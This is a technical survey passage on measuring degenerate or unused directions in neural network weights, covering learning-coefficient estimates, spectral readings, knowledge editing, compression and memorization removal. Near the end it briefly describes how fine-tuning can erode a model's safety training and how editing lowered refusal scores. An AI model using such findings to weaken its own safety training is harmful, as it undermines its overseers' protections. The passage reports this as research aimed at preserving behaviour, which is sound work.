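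$$V = V_{\text{ball}}\cdot\mathbb{E}\left[r(u)^d\right],$$

where $V_{\text{ball}}$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1. Because the comparison is with the network's own predictions, the method works at any point in training. It also needs only about 100 directions, compared with thousands of SGLD steps.

The estimator is unbiased, but in a large network almost every estimate is far too small, because a few rare directions contribute nearly all of the volume. Suppose the region is a 1,000-dimensional ellipsoid in which half of the semi-axes have length 1 and half have length 10. Its volume equals that of a ball with radius $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.16$. But a random direction mixes all the axes, and the short ones limit the distance from the center to the boundary, which is typically about 1.41. The volume estimate scales with the thousandth power of this distance, so it is typically about 350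 orders of magnitude too small.

Scherlis and Belrose reduce the error by sampling flat directions more often and correcting for the unequal sampling. They use the gradient statistics that the Adam optimizer already stores to identify weights along which the loss is flat. Since large overestimates are very unlikely, they treat the method that gives the largest volume estimate as the most accurate. Surprisingly, the full matrix of second derivatives gave almost no improvement, while its diagonal worked much better.

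Some symmetries let the weights move any distance in a straight line, so the region's volume can be infinite. Pixels that were blank in every digit image had this effect. The method therefore replaces volume with the probability that random initialization would land in the region. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, the estimated probability was one in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$.

This is about 39 bits per weight, more than the 32 bits needed to store a weight in single precision, so the estimate is only a loose upper limit on the information in the network. Comparisons between networks are more useful. The estimated volume fell during training, and it was smaller for an image classifier that the researchers deliberately trained to generalize poorly than for a normal one.

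The rate at which the volume grows with the cut-off should also give the learning coefficient. Scherlis and Belrose found that the volume grew roughly as the cut-off to the power $d/2$, as it would for a regular model. They suggest that their choice of KL divergence or of the initialization distribution explains this, but the sampling method alone would be enough. A random direction almost always has a regular component, so the distance along it to the cut-off grows as the square root of the cut-off, even if the minimum is highly degenerate. The result therefore isn't good evidence against low learning coefficients.

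### Can sampling locate the degeneracy?

The LLC is a single number for the whole neighbourhood. To find which part of a network is degenerate, researchers compute a refined LLC by sampling only the weights of one component, such as a layer or an attention head, and freezing the rest. They can also measure the loss on a subset of the data to see how precisely the weights must be set for that kind of input.

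Hitchcock and Hoogland estimated refined LLCs for individual attention heads in a four-layer transformer and followed them through training. RMSPropSGLD gave similar curves over a range of step sizes, while SGLD didn't. No exact values were available to check the estimates against, so the agreement between curves shows only that the estimates are consistent.

The refined LLCs of a network's components don't add up to the LLC of the whole network. In the two-weight network at $(1,1)$, each weight has a refined LLC of $\tfrac12$ when we freeze the other, and the whole network also has an LLC of $\tfrac12$. At the origin, with a true product of zero, each weight has a refined LLC of 0 because changing it doesn't affect the output while the other weight is frozen at zero. The whole network still has an LLC of $\tfrac12$. A low refined LLC therefore shows only that a component is degenerate while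 the rest of the network stays fixed.

In principle, the spread of the samples could identify individual directions. For a million examples and $\gamma = 1$, a sampler at equilibrium would give these standard deviations:

| Loss along the direction | Standard deviation | If $n\beta$ increases 16-fold |
|---|---|---|
| $w^2$ | 0.0026 | Falls to a quarter |
| $w^4$ | 0.035 | Falls to half |
| Constant (symmetry) | 1 | Stays the same |

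The flattest directions would then be the eigenvectors of the samples' covariance matrix with the largest eigenvalues. Sampling at two temperatures could distinguish a dead direction from a sloppy one, because the spread of samples along each shrinks at a different rate as the temperature falls.

Reaching equilibrium is difficult. In the 50,000-step configuration, even a symmetry direction spreads only to about 0.03, so it looks much like a direction where the loss rises as $w^4$. Symmetry directions would also dominate the covariance matrix, as they dominate the bottom of the Fisher spectrum. Scherlis and Belrose suggest using SGLD to propose directions for their volume estimate, but leave this to future work.

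Other recent methods calculate covariances between losses instead of between weights, so they identify related data rather than directions in weight space. *The Loss Kernel* compares inputs by how their losses vary together as the weights move around a trained network. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of covariance to estimate how training on one example affects the loss on another.

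Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, come closer to locating structure in the network. For each attention head and each token in the data, they calculate a "susceptibility", which measures how the head's average rise in loss would change if that token counted slightly more in training. The susceptibility is minus the covariance, over the sampled weights, between the head's rise in loss and the token's loss relative to the average. A singular value decomposition of the table of susceptibilities then finds groups of heads that respond together to groups of tokens. Because each head contains thousands of weights, a pattern over heads doesn't specify a dead direction.

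### Stages of training and patterning

Lau and colleagues used the LLC to study how training choices affect complexity. In ResNet18, higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all gave lower LLC estimates and higher test accuracy. Training loss couldn't be used to tell the networks apart because it reached zero in most cases. These results fit the idea that SGD noise favours degenerate solutions, but they don't show that the lower LLC caused the better accuracy.

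During training, the LLC can reveal when a network's internal structure changes. Furman and Lau tracked it in a deep linear network that learned in steps. At each step, the loss fell, the rank of the network's overall matrix increased, and the LLC estimate rose. The loss alone would have revealed these steps. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes similar jumps in the LLC of other networks when new internal structure forms, but notes that most of these networks are small and that validation is preliminary.

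Lee and colleagues found that the effect of a training example also depends on the stage of training. They used a two-layer linear network that first learns to separate animals from plants and later mammals from birds. The example "dog" helped the network learn about sparrows early in training but hindered this learning later. Retraining without the example gave a similar pattern. Leaving it out only during the stage when its estimated influence peaked had a larger effect than leaving it out at other times. In language models, influence between tokens changed abruptly at known stages of training.

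Wang and Murfet use susceptibilities to change what a network learns, a method they call patterning. Their first target was the induction circuit, a group of attention heads that continues repeated sequences. After "the cat" has appeared once, the circuit helps predict "cat" the next time "the" appears. In a two-layer language model with 3 million parameters, they identified the tokens most closely tied to this circuit and trained new models with those tokens weighted differently. Ignoring them almost entirely prevented the circuit from forming. Giving them two or four times their normal weight made it form earlier, and at four times the models often had three induction heads instead of one or two.

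The second experiment targeted the LLC directly. Transformers learned to classify sequences of parentheses from data that fitted two rules equally well. A model could check that the parentheses were correctly nested, or only that there were equal numbers of each kind. When two solutions have equal loss, Bayesian inference favours the one with the lower LLC. Wang and Murfet therefore looked for training examples that would raise one solution's LLC more than the other's, and added more of them.

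They trained 100 new models on each dataset and tested them on sequences with equal counts but incorrect nesting, where a score near 1 means that the model checks nesting:

| Training data | Effect on the LLC | Mean test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 0.310 |
| More "almost nested" sequences | Rises for nesting, hardly changes for counting | 0.004 |
| More "almost equal" sequences | Falls for both, most for nesting | 0.497 |

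The first change worked as intended, and all 100 models learned to count. The second should have raised the LLC of the counting solution but lowered it instead. The nesting solution's LLC fell further, and the models still shifted towards nesting. In both cases, the difference in LLC correctly predicted which rule would become more common. This doesn't prove that the LLC caused the shifts, because the added examples also alter the gradients used in training.

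Hitchcock and Hoogland write that researchers have used the LLC in language models with up to about 100 million weights. *Math for AI safety* reports that researchers have used related estimators to find tens of thousands of candidate structures in a language model with a billion weights.

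## Do the methods agree on the same networks?

The methods measure different things, so their results need not match.

| Method | What it returns | What it needs | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalues of the whole Fisher matrix | A count of small eigenvalues, and mixtures of dead directions | Gradients on many examples, hundreds of matrix–vector products | KL orders, or which directions are symmetries |
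| Activation matrix $A$ | Unused directions in a layer's input | Forward passes | Directions that only later layers ignore, KL orders |
| Gradient matrix $G$ | Directions in a layer's output with no first-order effect | Forward and backward passes | Changes that are flat only across two layers, KL orders |
| Formulas in the weights | Exact directions | The weights and the architecture | Degeneracy that depends on data, unknown symmetries |
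| Scan along a line | The KL order of one direction | A candidate direction, forward passes at 16 distances | Directions nobody nominated, their share of $\lambda$ |
| Sampling (LLC) | One number for a network or component | Thousands of gradient steps, tuned settings | Individual directions and their orders |
| Distances along random directions | The volume of near-optimal weights | Forward passes along about 100 directions | Rare flat directions that hold most of the volume |

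Few experiments have applied two of these methods to the same networks. The ones described here come from Shirodkar's 2026 papers and mostly compare the LLC with "spectral readings", the numbers computed from $A$ and $G$.

### Networks with a known learning coefficient

Shirodkar and Narayanan used the 14 two-layer linear networks from their detection test, which have ten inputs, $H$ hidden units, five outputs and a target of rank $r$. For these sizes, the formula by Aoyagi and Watanabe reduces to

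$$\lambda = \tfrac12\,(5H + 10r - Hr),$$

which ranges from 9 to 25. The spectral readings come from the output layer.

| Quantity | Rank correlation with exact $\lambda$ |
|---|---|
| Smallest positive eigenvalue of $G$ | −0.95 to −0.98 |
| Log-volume of $G$ | −0.94 to −0.98 |
| Smallest singular value of the activations | 0.89 |
| LLC with fixed settings | 0.98 |
| $H$ times $r$ | 0.99 |
| $r$ alone | 0.93 |

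The first two rows give ranges because the paper's tables differ slightly from each other. Multiplying $H$ by $r$ requires no measurement, yet ranks the networks better than any of the methods. Shirodkar and Narayanan therefore treat this comparison as a sanity check that any sensible measure of complexity would pass.

They predicted the negative signs by assuming that a larger $\lambda$ means a more degenerate network, but it means a less degenerate one. With five hidden units, raising the target's rank from 1 to 5 raises $\lambda$ from 15 to 25 and lowers the number of dead directions at the most degenerate solutions from 61 to 25. A simpler explanation is that a more flexible model fits more of the noise in its training data, which leaves smaller residuals and therefore smaller gradients at the output, where the gradient is the residual. At the hidden layer, the log-volume's correlation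 with $\lambda$ was only −0.10. Doubling the noise weakened the output layer's correlation from −0.95 to −0.72.

Shirodkar and Narayanan checked the size of the LLC as well as its ranking by choosing the sampler's step size and localisation strength $\gamma$ to match the known $\lambda$. The estimates then averaged 99% of $\lambda$, with individual networks between 61% and 103%. One pair of settings could fit values of $\lambda$ from 9 to 25, which is some evidence for the method. But the result doesn't show that anyone could find those settings without knowing $\lambda$, and $\lambda$ is not known for an ordinary network.

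The tuned estimates also ranked the networks less well, with a correlation of 0.72. Shirodkar and Narayanan attribute this to errors of less than 1% that reorder nearly equal values. But the different values of $\lambda$ among the 14 all differ by more than 2%, so the errors must have been larger.

A harder check is to compare the methods across random seeds and noise levels with $H$ and $r$ fixed, so that $\lambda$ is constant. The median rank correlation with the LLC was then −0.40 for the smallest eigenvalue of $G$, −0.30 for the log-volume of $G$ and 0.10 for the activations. Most of the agreement between the methods therefore comes from differences in $H$ and $r$.

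### When λ is constant

The second family contains 24 linear networks with three weight matrices, 20 inputs and outputs, hidden layers of width 16 to 128, and targets of rank 16 to 19. $\lambda$ is exactly 200 for every network with hidden layers wider than 20, so a good estimator should give about the same number for all of them. The LLC estimates for the whole family ranged from 3.7 to 6.7, and for a given target they rose by about 40% between widths 32 and 128.

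Shirodkar and Narayanan attribute the mismatch to the difference between local and global coefficients. The formula gives the global coefficient, while the LLC describes the particular weights that training reached. But Hitchcock and Hoogland explain that the global coefficient is the lowest of the local ones. The true LLC at any exact solution is therefore at least 200, so the difference between local and global coefficients can't explain an estimate of 5.

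Strong localisation is a more likely cause. At a typical solution, 400 regular directions each contribute $\tfrac12$ to $\lambda$. If the loss pulls on each direction with only 2.5% of the strength of the $\gamma$ term, even a perfect sampler would give an estimate of about 5 from them. The estimate would then depend on how steep the loss is, which can change with width even when $\lambda$ doesn't.

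The estimates depended heavily on the settings. Two other ways of choosing the settings gave estimates of 0.16 to 0.50 and 0.014 to 0.081 for the same trained networks. The lowest estimates came from picking, for each network, the settings whose results varied least. Shirodkar and Narayanan note that this rule favours settings that keep the chain too close to its starting point.

The spectral readings stayed constant as the hidden layers widened. This is a weak success, because the readings came from the output layer, which always has 20 units. At a fixed width, both the spectral readings and the LLC changed with the target's rank, although $\lambda$ doesn't depend on that rank.

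Shirodkar also tested whether KL orders from scans can be combined into $\lambda$. His rule gave the exact values of $\lambda$ and $m$ for 12 simple models, such as chains with one weight per layer. It failed on all five wider linear networks, whose target was zero:

| Layer widths | $\lambda$ from combined orders | Exact $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2 | 4 | 3/2 |
| 3, 2, 3 | 6 | 5/2 |
| 4, 2, 4 | 8 | 7/2 |
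| 3, 3, 3 | 9 | 7/2 |
| 3, 2, 2, 3 | 1/2 | 2 |

In the two-layer cases, the scans found order 1 along every weight, so the rule returned half the number of weights, as it would for a regular model. Shirodkar gets the right answer by detecting this type of singularity and then applying Aoyagi's formula. This works for linear networks but can't be used for the many architectures that have no such formula.

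### Transformers of different widths

Shirodkar and Narayanan next trained 120 small transformers on modular addition, 30 at each of four widths, and analysed the 101 that learned to generalize.

| Width | Smallest positive eigenvalue of $G$ | Log-volume of $G$ | Smallest singular value of activations | LLC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | $2.2 \times 10^{-6}$ | −394 | 0.011 | 821 |
| 64 | $4.2 \times 10^{-11}$ | −1,090 | 0.0089 | 517 |
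| 128 | $1.9 \times 10^{-22}$ | −3,260 | 0.0024 | 666 |
| 256 | $5.0 \times 10^{-24}$ | −7,520 | 0.00025 | 627 |
| Rank correlation with width | −0.91 | −0.97 | −0.65 | −0.10 |

The spectral readings differ between transformer widths, but the LLC stays flat. Nobody knows the exact $\lambda$ of these transformers, so we can't tell from this experiment which result is right. The flat LLC could be correct, because $\lambda$ can stay constant as a network widens, as it does in the linear family.

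The spectral trend could have causes other than dead directions. The log-volume sums more terms in a wider layer, so an eightfold increase in width would make it about eight times as large even if the typical eigenvalue stayed the same, whereas it grew 19-fold.

The scale of $G$ was also smaller at width 256 than at width 32. The recipe discards eigenvalues below about $10^{-15}$ times the largest, so at width 256 the largest eigenvalue is at most about $5 \times 10^{-9}$. At width 32 it must be at least $2.2 \times 10^{-6}$. The largest eigenvalue therefore shrank by a factor of at least 440, perhaps partly because the wider networks made more confident predictions.

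The LLC comparison has two problems of its own. The sampler used $\gamma = 1{,}000$ at the two smaller widths and 300 at the two larger ones, and this difference could hide a real trend across widths or create a false one. The LLC values also come from an earlier run of the experiment than the spectral readings.

Running the chains about nine times longer at width 128 reduced the variation between trained networks only from 80 to 76. This rules out short chains as the main source of that variation, but this test can't detect a bias from $\gamma$.

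The methods' measurements can also change by very different amounts during training. After the parity network had learned its task, the Fisher term along the dying direction changed by a factor of 870,000, while the LLC changed by only 10%. These results are compatible because a single direction contributes at most $\tfrac12$ to the LLC, however far its eigenvalue falls. However, the settings for this LLC run failed the researchers' later convergence check.

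### Comparing one layer at a time

The closest agreement comes from Shirodkar's comparison of seven optimizers on a one-block transformer. He sampled the weights of the feedforward and attention parts separately to get a refined LLC for each. He then compared the results with an "effective dimension", which he calculated from $A$ and $G$:

$$\hat\lambda_{\text{eff}} = \tfrac12 \sum_i \frac{h_i}{h_i + c}.$$

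Here each $h_i$ is the product of an eigenvalue of $A$ and an eigenvalue of $G$, and $c = 0.1$ is a cut-off. An $h_i$ far above $c$ adds $\tfrac12$, and one far below it adds almost nothing.

| Optimizer | Feedforward LLC | Feedforward $\hat\lambda_{\text{eff}}$ | Attention LLC | Attention $\hat\lambda_{\text{eff}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 756 | 65 | 624 | 191 |
| Muon | 17 | 9 | 175 | 22 |
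| Muon with weight decay | 27 | 6 | 146 | 14 |
| AdamW | 23 | 20 | 352 | 140 |
| AdamW, matched settings | 55 | 12 | 634 | 198 |
| Symmetry-respecting Muon | 66 | 49 | 207 | 122 |
| DDCAdam | 0.4 | 0.0 | 230 | 258 |

The rank correlation between the two measures is 0.82 for the feedforward part and 0.79 for attention. Counting nonzero eigenvalues reached only 0.29, because it gives a barely used direction the same weight as an important one. In attention, the two measures rank all the optimizers except DDCAdam, six of the seven, in the same order. The feedforward result depends more on its extremes, and its correlation falls to 0.5 without SGD and DDCAdam.

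For DDCAdam's feedforward part, whose input had become almost constant, both measures correctly return a value near zero.

Some agreement is expected, because a perfect sampler in a quadratic basin would return the same formula, with $c = \gamma/(n\beta)$. The match suggests that the refined LLC in these networks mostly reflects how many directions have noticeable curvature. It doesn't test whether either measure detects additional flatness at higher orders, because the effective dimension uses no information beyond second derivatives.

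The KL order could not replace the LLC. Shirodkar's scan gave order 3 for both the SGD and AdamW networks, but their feedforward LLCs differed by a factor of 33.

A simpler method is to count dead units in a single forward pass. For 18 checkpoints of eight-layer transformers with 16,384 hidden units, Shirodkar estimated complexity as

$$\hat\lambda = \frac{16{,}384}{2} - N_{\text{dead}}\left(\tfrac12 - \tfrac16\right),$$

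where $N_{\text{dead}}$ is the number of dead units and $\tfrac16$ is the value of $1/(2k)$ for order 3. This formula treats each unit as one parameter, although a unit has many weights. The estimates were around 8,000, compared with LLCs of 42 to 151, so only the ranking is comparable.

The sampler gave no usable estimate for seven of the 18 checkpoints. On the other 11, the rank correlation was 0.66, and on the seven distinct models among them it was 0.71. Most of that correlation arises because the five models trained with symmetry-respecting Muon had fewer dead units and higher LLCs than the two trained with standard Muon. Among the five alone, the correlation was 0.2. The count can distinguish models trained with these two optimizers, but it is much less useful for comparing similar networks.

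### What each measurement costs

Shirodkar and Narayanan timed the methods on one checkpoint of the parity network, with hidden layers of width 500 and 2,048 examples.

| Measurement | Main computation | Time | Saving relative to LLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest singular value of activations | One forward pass and a singular value decomposition | 38 ms | 130-fold |
| Smallest eigenvalue of $G$ | Backward passes and an eigendecomposition | 16 ms | 300-fold |
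| LLC | 4,400 forward–backward passes | 4,890 ms | – |

The log-volume of $G$ takes no extra work once its eigenvalues are known. The LLC time doesn't include calibration, which typically meant testing 25 combinations of settings. Running those tests at full length would add 110,000 passes. For an eight-layer transformer, calibration and estimation together took 453 seconds, while a scan took 18 seconds. However, the scan gives the order of only one direction.

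The speedup would probably be less than 300-fold for an accurate measurement. The timing test used about four examples per hidden unit, while Shirodkar and Narayanan recommend at least 100 gradient samples per unit. If the total computation time grew in proportion to the number of samples, the speedup would shrink to about 12-fold.

The savings also change with width $h$, because the time for an eigendecomposition grows as $h^3$. Shirodkar and Narayanan expect the gradient reading to become slower than the activation reading at widths of around 10,000. By their formula, however, the activation decomposition takes time proportional to $Nh^2$ for $N$ examples. Avoiding false zeros requires at least as many examples as units, so this time also grows at least as fast as $h^3$. The activation reading's advantage at large widths must therefore come mainly from avoiding backward passes.

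At the recommended sample size and with batches of 128, the gradient reading needs about $0.78h$ forward–backward passes for a network of width $h$. It would need as many passes as the LLC (4,400) at a width of about 5,600. These counts exclude the eigendecomposition and the LLC's calibration.

### What would a fair test need?

A fair test needs networks in which the exact local $\lambda$ varies while the width, target rank and number of weights stay the same. The earlier linear network with five hidden units is a small example, because multiplying width by rank can't distinguish its solutions with $\lambda = 29$ from those with $\lambda = 30$. Hitchcock and Hoogland's method can generate deeper examples.

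All settings should be chosen on a separate set of networks. These are the step size, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ for sampling, and the layer and numerical cut-off for the spectral readings. The layer is included because Shirodkar and Narayanan chose the output layer using the same 14 networks on which they report its correlation with $\lambda$. The comparison should count failed chains as failures and include calibration in the total compute.

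Hitchcock and Hoogland's "order preservation rate" would be a suitable score. It is the proportion of pairs of networks that a method orders correctly, so it also works for spectral readings, which aren't on the same scale as $\lambda$. They calculate it over a range of step sizes, which shows how much a sampler's ranking depends on tuning.

The test should also include nonlinear networks with duplicated tanh units, whose extra flatness linear networks can't reproduce.

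## Does the network really not use these directions?

Unless it comes from an exact symmetry, a direction that looks dead on one set of inputs may matter on another. Shirodkar and Narayanan found a possible example in Gemma 4, a family of Google models that process text, images and, in some versions, audio. On text alone, two of these models had a nearly dead direction in the residual stream, the vector that each block of a transformer reads and adds to.

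### Gemma 4 and the inputs it didn't see

Shirodkar and Narayanan recorded the residual stream after every block, subtracted the mean and computed the smallest singular value, which measures the variation along the flattest direction. When a block adds its output $\delta$ to the stream $x$, the variance along a direction $u$ becomes

$$\mathrm{Var}(x \cdot u) + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(x \cdot u,\, \delta \cdot u) + \mathrm{Var}(\delta \cdot u).$$

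The smallest singular value can therefore fall only if a block's output partly cancels variation that is already in the stream.

In 12 of the 14 pretrained models from the LayerNorm test, it never fell below its value at the input. The exceptions were two Gemma 4 models. In E4B, it dropped to 3% of the input value at block 23 of 42 and then recovered. In the 31B model, it dropped to 3% at block 53 of 60 and was still only 5% at the output. Six earlier Gemma models passed the same test, while all five Gemma 4 versions failed it. The drops occurred mostly in the feedforward layers and were present before any instruction tuning, so instruction tuning did not cause them.

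A direction can appear unused because the data lack a type of input. Suppose that image tokens make up a share $p$ of all tokens and have mean 0 and variance 1 along $u$, while all other tokens are zero along $u$. The overall variance along $u$ is then $p$. In text-only data it is zero, so changing the next layer's weights along $u$ has no effect on text but can change the response to every image.

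Shirodkar and Narayanan tested this explanation by adding photographs and, for E4B, recorded speech. Along E4B's flattest direction on text, the spread rose from 0.20 to 0.39 with photographs and to 0.54 with photographs and speech. They conclude that the dip "dissolves" and that the direction was dead only for text.

Their own numbers support a weaker conclusion. With all three types of input, the smallest singular value at the worst block was 0.24, only slightly above the 0.20 for text and about one-fortieth of the value at the output. At the block with the dip, the new flattest direction had a cosine of 0.97 with the old one, so the extra inputs rotated the nearly dead direction by about 14 degrees but did not remove it.

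In the 31B model, which has no audio input, the smallest singular value stayed at about 0.02 on images. This is 7.9 times the rounding error of a single-precision forward pass, so it is small but not zero. A 16-bit forward pass would have given a false zero at every block. Shirodkar and Narayanan call this direction intrinsic to the model and leave its cause open, though a change in the training recipe is one candidate. But they tested only ImageNet photographs, and charts or screenshots might still produce variation along it.

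These measurements also don't show whether later layers use the small variation that remains. To find that out, we have to change the weights. What we can expect from a change depends on why the direction looks flat:

| Why the direction looks flat | Inputs it applies to | How far we can move |
|---|---|---|
| Exact symmetry | All | Any distance along the symmetry's path |
| Activations constant at zero on the data | Inputs like the data | Any distance, if other weights stay fixed |
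| Gradients zero on the data | Inputs like the data | A small step |
| Small but nonzero response | Inputs like the data | Until the total effect matters |

### Writing facts into unused directions

Knowledge editing changes individual facts in a language model without retraining it. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) makes these changes in directions that the model's existing knowledge hardly uses. It treats the second matrix $W$ of a feedforward layer as a lookup table. The input, the key $k$, encodes a subject and a relation, such as "the capital of France", and the output $Wk$ encodes the answer.

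To protect existing knowledge, they collect the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia as the columns of a matrix $K_0$. They compute $K_0K_0^T$, which is the layer's $A$ up to a constant factor, and keep only eigenvectors with eigenvalues below 0.01. If $P$ is the projection onto these eigenvectors and $\Delta$ is the desired edit, they add $\Delta P$ to the weights. For a protected key, $Pk \approx 0$, so

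$$(W + \Delta P)\,k \approx Wk.$$

They compared this method with MEMIT, an earlier one that penalizes changes to protected keys but doesn't rule them out. After 2,000 edits with deliberately false facts, the scores in percent were:

| Model | Edits that worked, MEMIT | Edits that worked, AlphaEdit | Related facts: before editing | Related facts: MEMIT | Related facts: AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
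| LLaMA3, 8B | 65.7 | 98.9 | 89.5 | 51.6 | 67.9 |
| GPT-J, 6B | 98.6 | 99.8 | 83.1 | 63.6 | 75.5 |
| GPT2-XL, 1.5B | 94.7 | 99.5 | 78.5 | 60.5 | 66.4 |

LLaMA3 also kept its scores on six general language tasks after 3,000 edits with AlphaEdit, while its scores approached zero with the older methods. So the directions had room for new facts. But AlphaEdit still damaged related facts in every model, probably because those facts' keys share some of the components that the edit uses.

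The projection can also make an edit harder, because it weakens the update when the new fact's key lies largely in protected directions (*On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, 2026). If 90% of the key's squared length lies there, only 10% is left after projection. The smallest update that gives the same change in output is then $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.2$ times as large as it would be without the projection, and it has a correspondingly larger effect on any unprotected input that shares the remaining component.

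### How small effects add up

AlphaEdit's guarantee is exact only if the protected keys have no component in the chosen directions. Liu, Liu and Li (2026), in *BetaEdit*, explain that $K_0K_0^T$ usually has full rank, so no such directions exist. The cut-off merely selects directions with a small response. With a cut-off of $\tau$, one edit can change the outputs for the protected keys by a total squared amount of

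$$\lVert \Delta P K_0 \rVert^2 \le \tau\, \lVert \Delta P \rVert^2.$$

*FedAlphaEdit* (2026) notes another source of error: $K_0$ is only a finite sample of what the model knows.

These changes add up faster when they share a direction. Suppose each edit shifts one output by 0.001. If the signs are random, 2,000 edits typically shift it by about 0.045, but if all the shifts have the same sign, the total is 2. In LLaMA3, Liu and colleagues found that the disturbance to protected knowledge grew steadily over 2,000 edits and often exceeded MEMIT's. Their method restores the penalty on changes to protected keys and protects earlier edits, recomputing the projection every 1,000 edits. They report that it still works after 10,000 edits.

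*Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026), an independent replication, also found problems over longer runs. It matched the original success rates at 2,000 edits, but by 5,000 the rate had fallen to between 48% and 49% in all four models tested, about what guessing between the old and new answers would give. At 10,000 edits, the rate had risen again to 97.8% in GPT-J and 69.4% in LLaMA3 8B, but had not recovered in the other two models.

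Suresh and Hariharan suggest that the available directions may fill up, but this wouldn't explain the recoveries. They also don't rule out an error in the evaluation. The edited models wrote incoherent text, even at 2,000 edits. The published code could be at fault, or the edits could have caused damage that the success rate doesn't measure, since it only compares the probabilities of two answers.

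The method also failed at 2,000 edits on two newer models, with success rates of 49% for Phi-3 and 45% for Gemma-2. Gemma-2 normalizes the feedforward output before adding it to the residual stream, which may break the assumption that a change in $W$ has a simple additive effect.

In *CrispEdit*, Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues (2026) use the gradient matrix $G$ as well as $A$. They prove that this gives an edit at least as many available directions within a layer as using $A$ alone, though the additional directions may be flat only for small steps. On LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the method kept the average loss of general capability below 1%. Like Bushnaq and colleagues, they measure change from the original outputs, so the model doesn't have to be at a minimum.

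Over a long move, the weights can also leave the directions that were flat at the starting point. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) studies fine-tuning whose first steps avoid the directions that matter for a model's safety training. The curvature of the fine-tuning loss then bends the path into those directions, and the alignment loss grows as the fourth power of training time.

A simple calculation gives the same power. If the weights drift a distance proportional to $t^2$ into a sensitive direction, and the loss is quadratic in that direction, the damage is proportional to $t^4$, so training for twice as long does 16 times the damage. A projection computed only once, at the start of training, can't prevent this.

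### Deleting directions to compress a model

Compression is a more drastic test because it removes directions altogether. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos and Gennari do Nascimento, 2024) computes the principal components of each layer's activations on a set of calibration text, rotates the activations into that basis and drops the coordinates that vary least. It builds the rotation and deletion into the neighbouring weight matrices, which makes them smaller.

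The rotation is an exact symmetry, but the deletion changes the predictions because the deleted coordinates vary a little. With up to 25% of their weights removed, LLAMA-2 70B and OPT 66B kept 99% of their original performance on tasks without worked examples, and the much smaller Phi-2 kept 90%. On consumer graphics cards, the compressed LLAMA-2 70B needed 64% of the original computation.

These results show that large models can do without many low-variance directions on ordinary benchmarks, but not that those directions were dead. The method also ignores how strongly later layers respond to each direction. Deleting directions in one layer changes the activations in later ones, so SliceGPT computes each layer's eigenvectors after compressing the previous layers, as *IrekoGPT* (2026) explains.

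### Rare behaviour in flat directions

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, removed low-curvature parts of a network's weights and found that some skills depended on them. They estimated $A$ and $G$ for the feedforward matrices of OLMo-2 7B from about 20 million tokens. With the eigenvectors $v_j$ of $A$ and $u_i$ of $G$, any weight matrix splits into components:

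$$W = \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\, u_i v_j^T, \qquad C_{ij} = u_i^T W v_j.$$

Merullo and colleagues kept just enough of the components with the highest K-FAC curvature to account for 60% of the total, and set the others to zero. They did this for two of the three feedforward matrices in each of three layers.

The edit greatly reduced the recitation of memorized text. Among held-out training passages that the model had memorized, the share it repeated exactly fell from 99.9% to 3.4%. For famous quotations, it fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. A competing method, trained to suppress specific passages, still left 60% of the quotations intact. The effect on other skills varied widely:

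| Task | Performance kept after the edit |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Recitation of memorized text | 3–16% |

In one arithmetic problem, the edited model wrote the same steps as the original but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Common facts, such as a country's largest city, survived better than rare ones. Accuracy on questions about companies' chief executives fell by 78% relative to the original model.

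The removed components still affected the model's output on average. Together they held up to 40% of the estimated curvature in the edited matrices, and removing them raised the model's perplexity on ordinary text from 19.0 to 22.8, an increase in loss of about 0.18 per token. Each component had a small effect, but there were many, and the edit removed them all completely.

Memorized text is especially vulnerable because a direction can be sharply curved for one example but look nearly flat when curvature is averaged over all examples. Suppose that one example in a million has curvature 100 along a direction that no other example uses. The average curvature along that direction is only 0.0001, so a unit step raises the average loss by 0.00005 but raises that example's loss by 50. A mechanism that all examples share, with a curvature of only 1 for each, has a much higher average curvature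 of 1.

Merullo and colleagues write that the sharp directions of individual examples largely cancel in the average. In the Fisher matrix they are diluted rather than cancelled, because no example can contribute a negative amount. Merullo and colleagues also caution that low curvature doesn't prove that a skill relies on memorization, since a precise arithmetic mechanism used on few inputs would also have low curvature.

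The same procedure improved an image classifier trained with random labels on 10% of its images. Its recall of the wrong labels fell from 81.6% to 3.5%, and its accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. Losing rare behaviour can therefore help or harm, depending on whether we want that behaviour.

Removing much less of the network can suppress memorized text. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) selects weights by their influence on memorization during training. In Pythia-1B, ablating 0.02% of the weights nearly eliminated recitation of the tested passages with little effect on the loss for control text. In models of up to a billion parameters, intervening on a single attention head was enough. Much of what Merullo and colleagues removed was therefore probably unnecessary for suppressing recitation, and removing it may have caused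 some of the side effects.

### Which data should we measure on?

The data should include every kind of behaviour that the network has to keep, and we should measure flatness separately for each. Suppose that a group of examples makes up a share $p$ of the data and has its own Fisher matrix $F_g$. Since the other examples can't contribute a negative amount,

$$u^T F_g\, u \;\le\; \frac{u^T F\, u}{p}.$$

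If a group makes up one example in 10,000, an overall average of $10^{-6}$ implies only that the group's value is at most 0.01. The largest value across groups is therefore a safer criterion than the overall average. Neither bounds the value for groups missing from the data.

AlphaEdit's sample of Wikipedia facts doesn't directly represent requests that a model should refuse. Suresh and Hariharan found that LLaMA3's score on a test of appropriate refusals fell sharply after about 5,000 edits. Other abilities declined too, so this doesn't prove that the choice of data caused the drop, but a test on factual questions alone would not have revealed it.

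After choosing the data, we should make the full intended change and test it on fresh examples from each group. If the change is large or takes many steps, we need to measure flatness again along the way.

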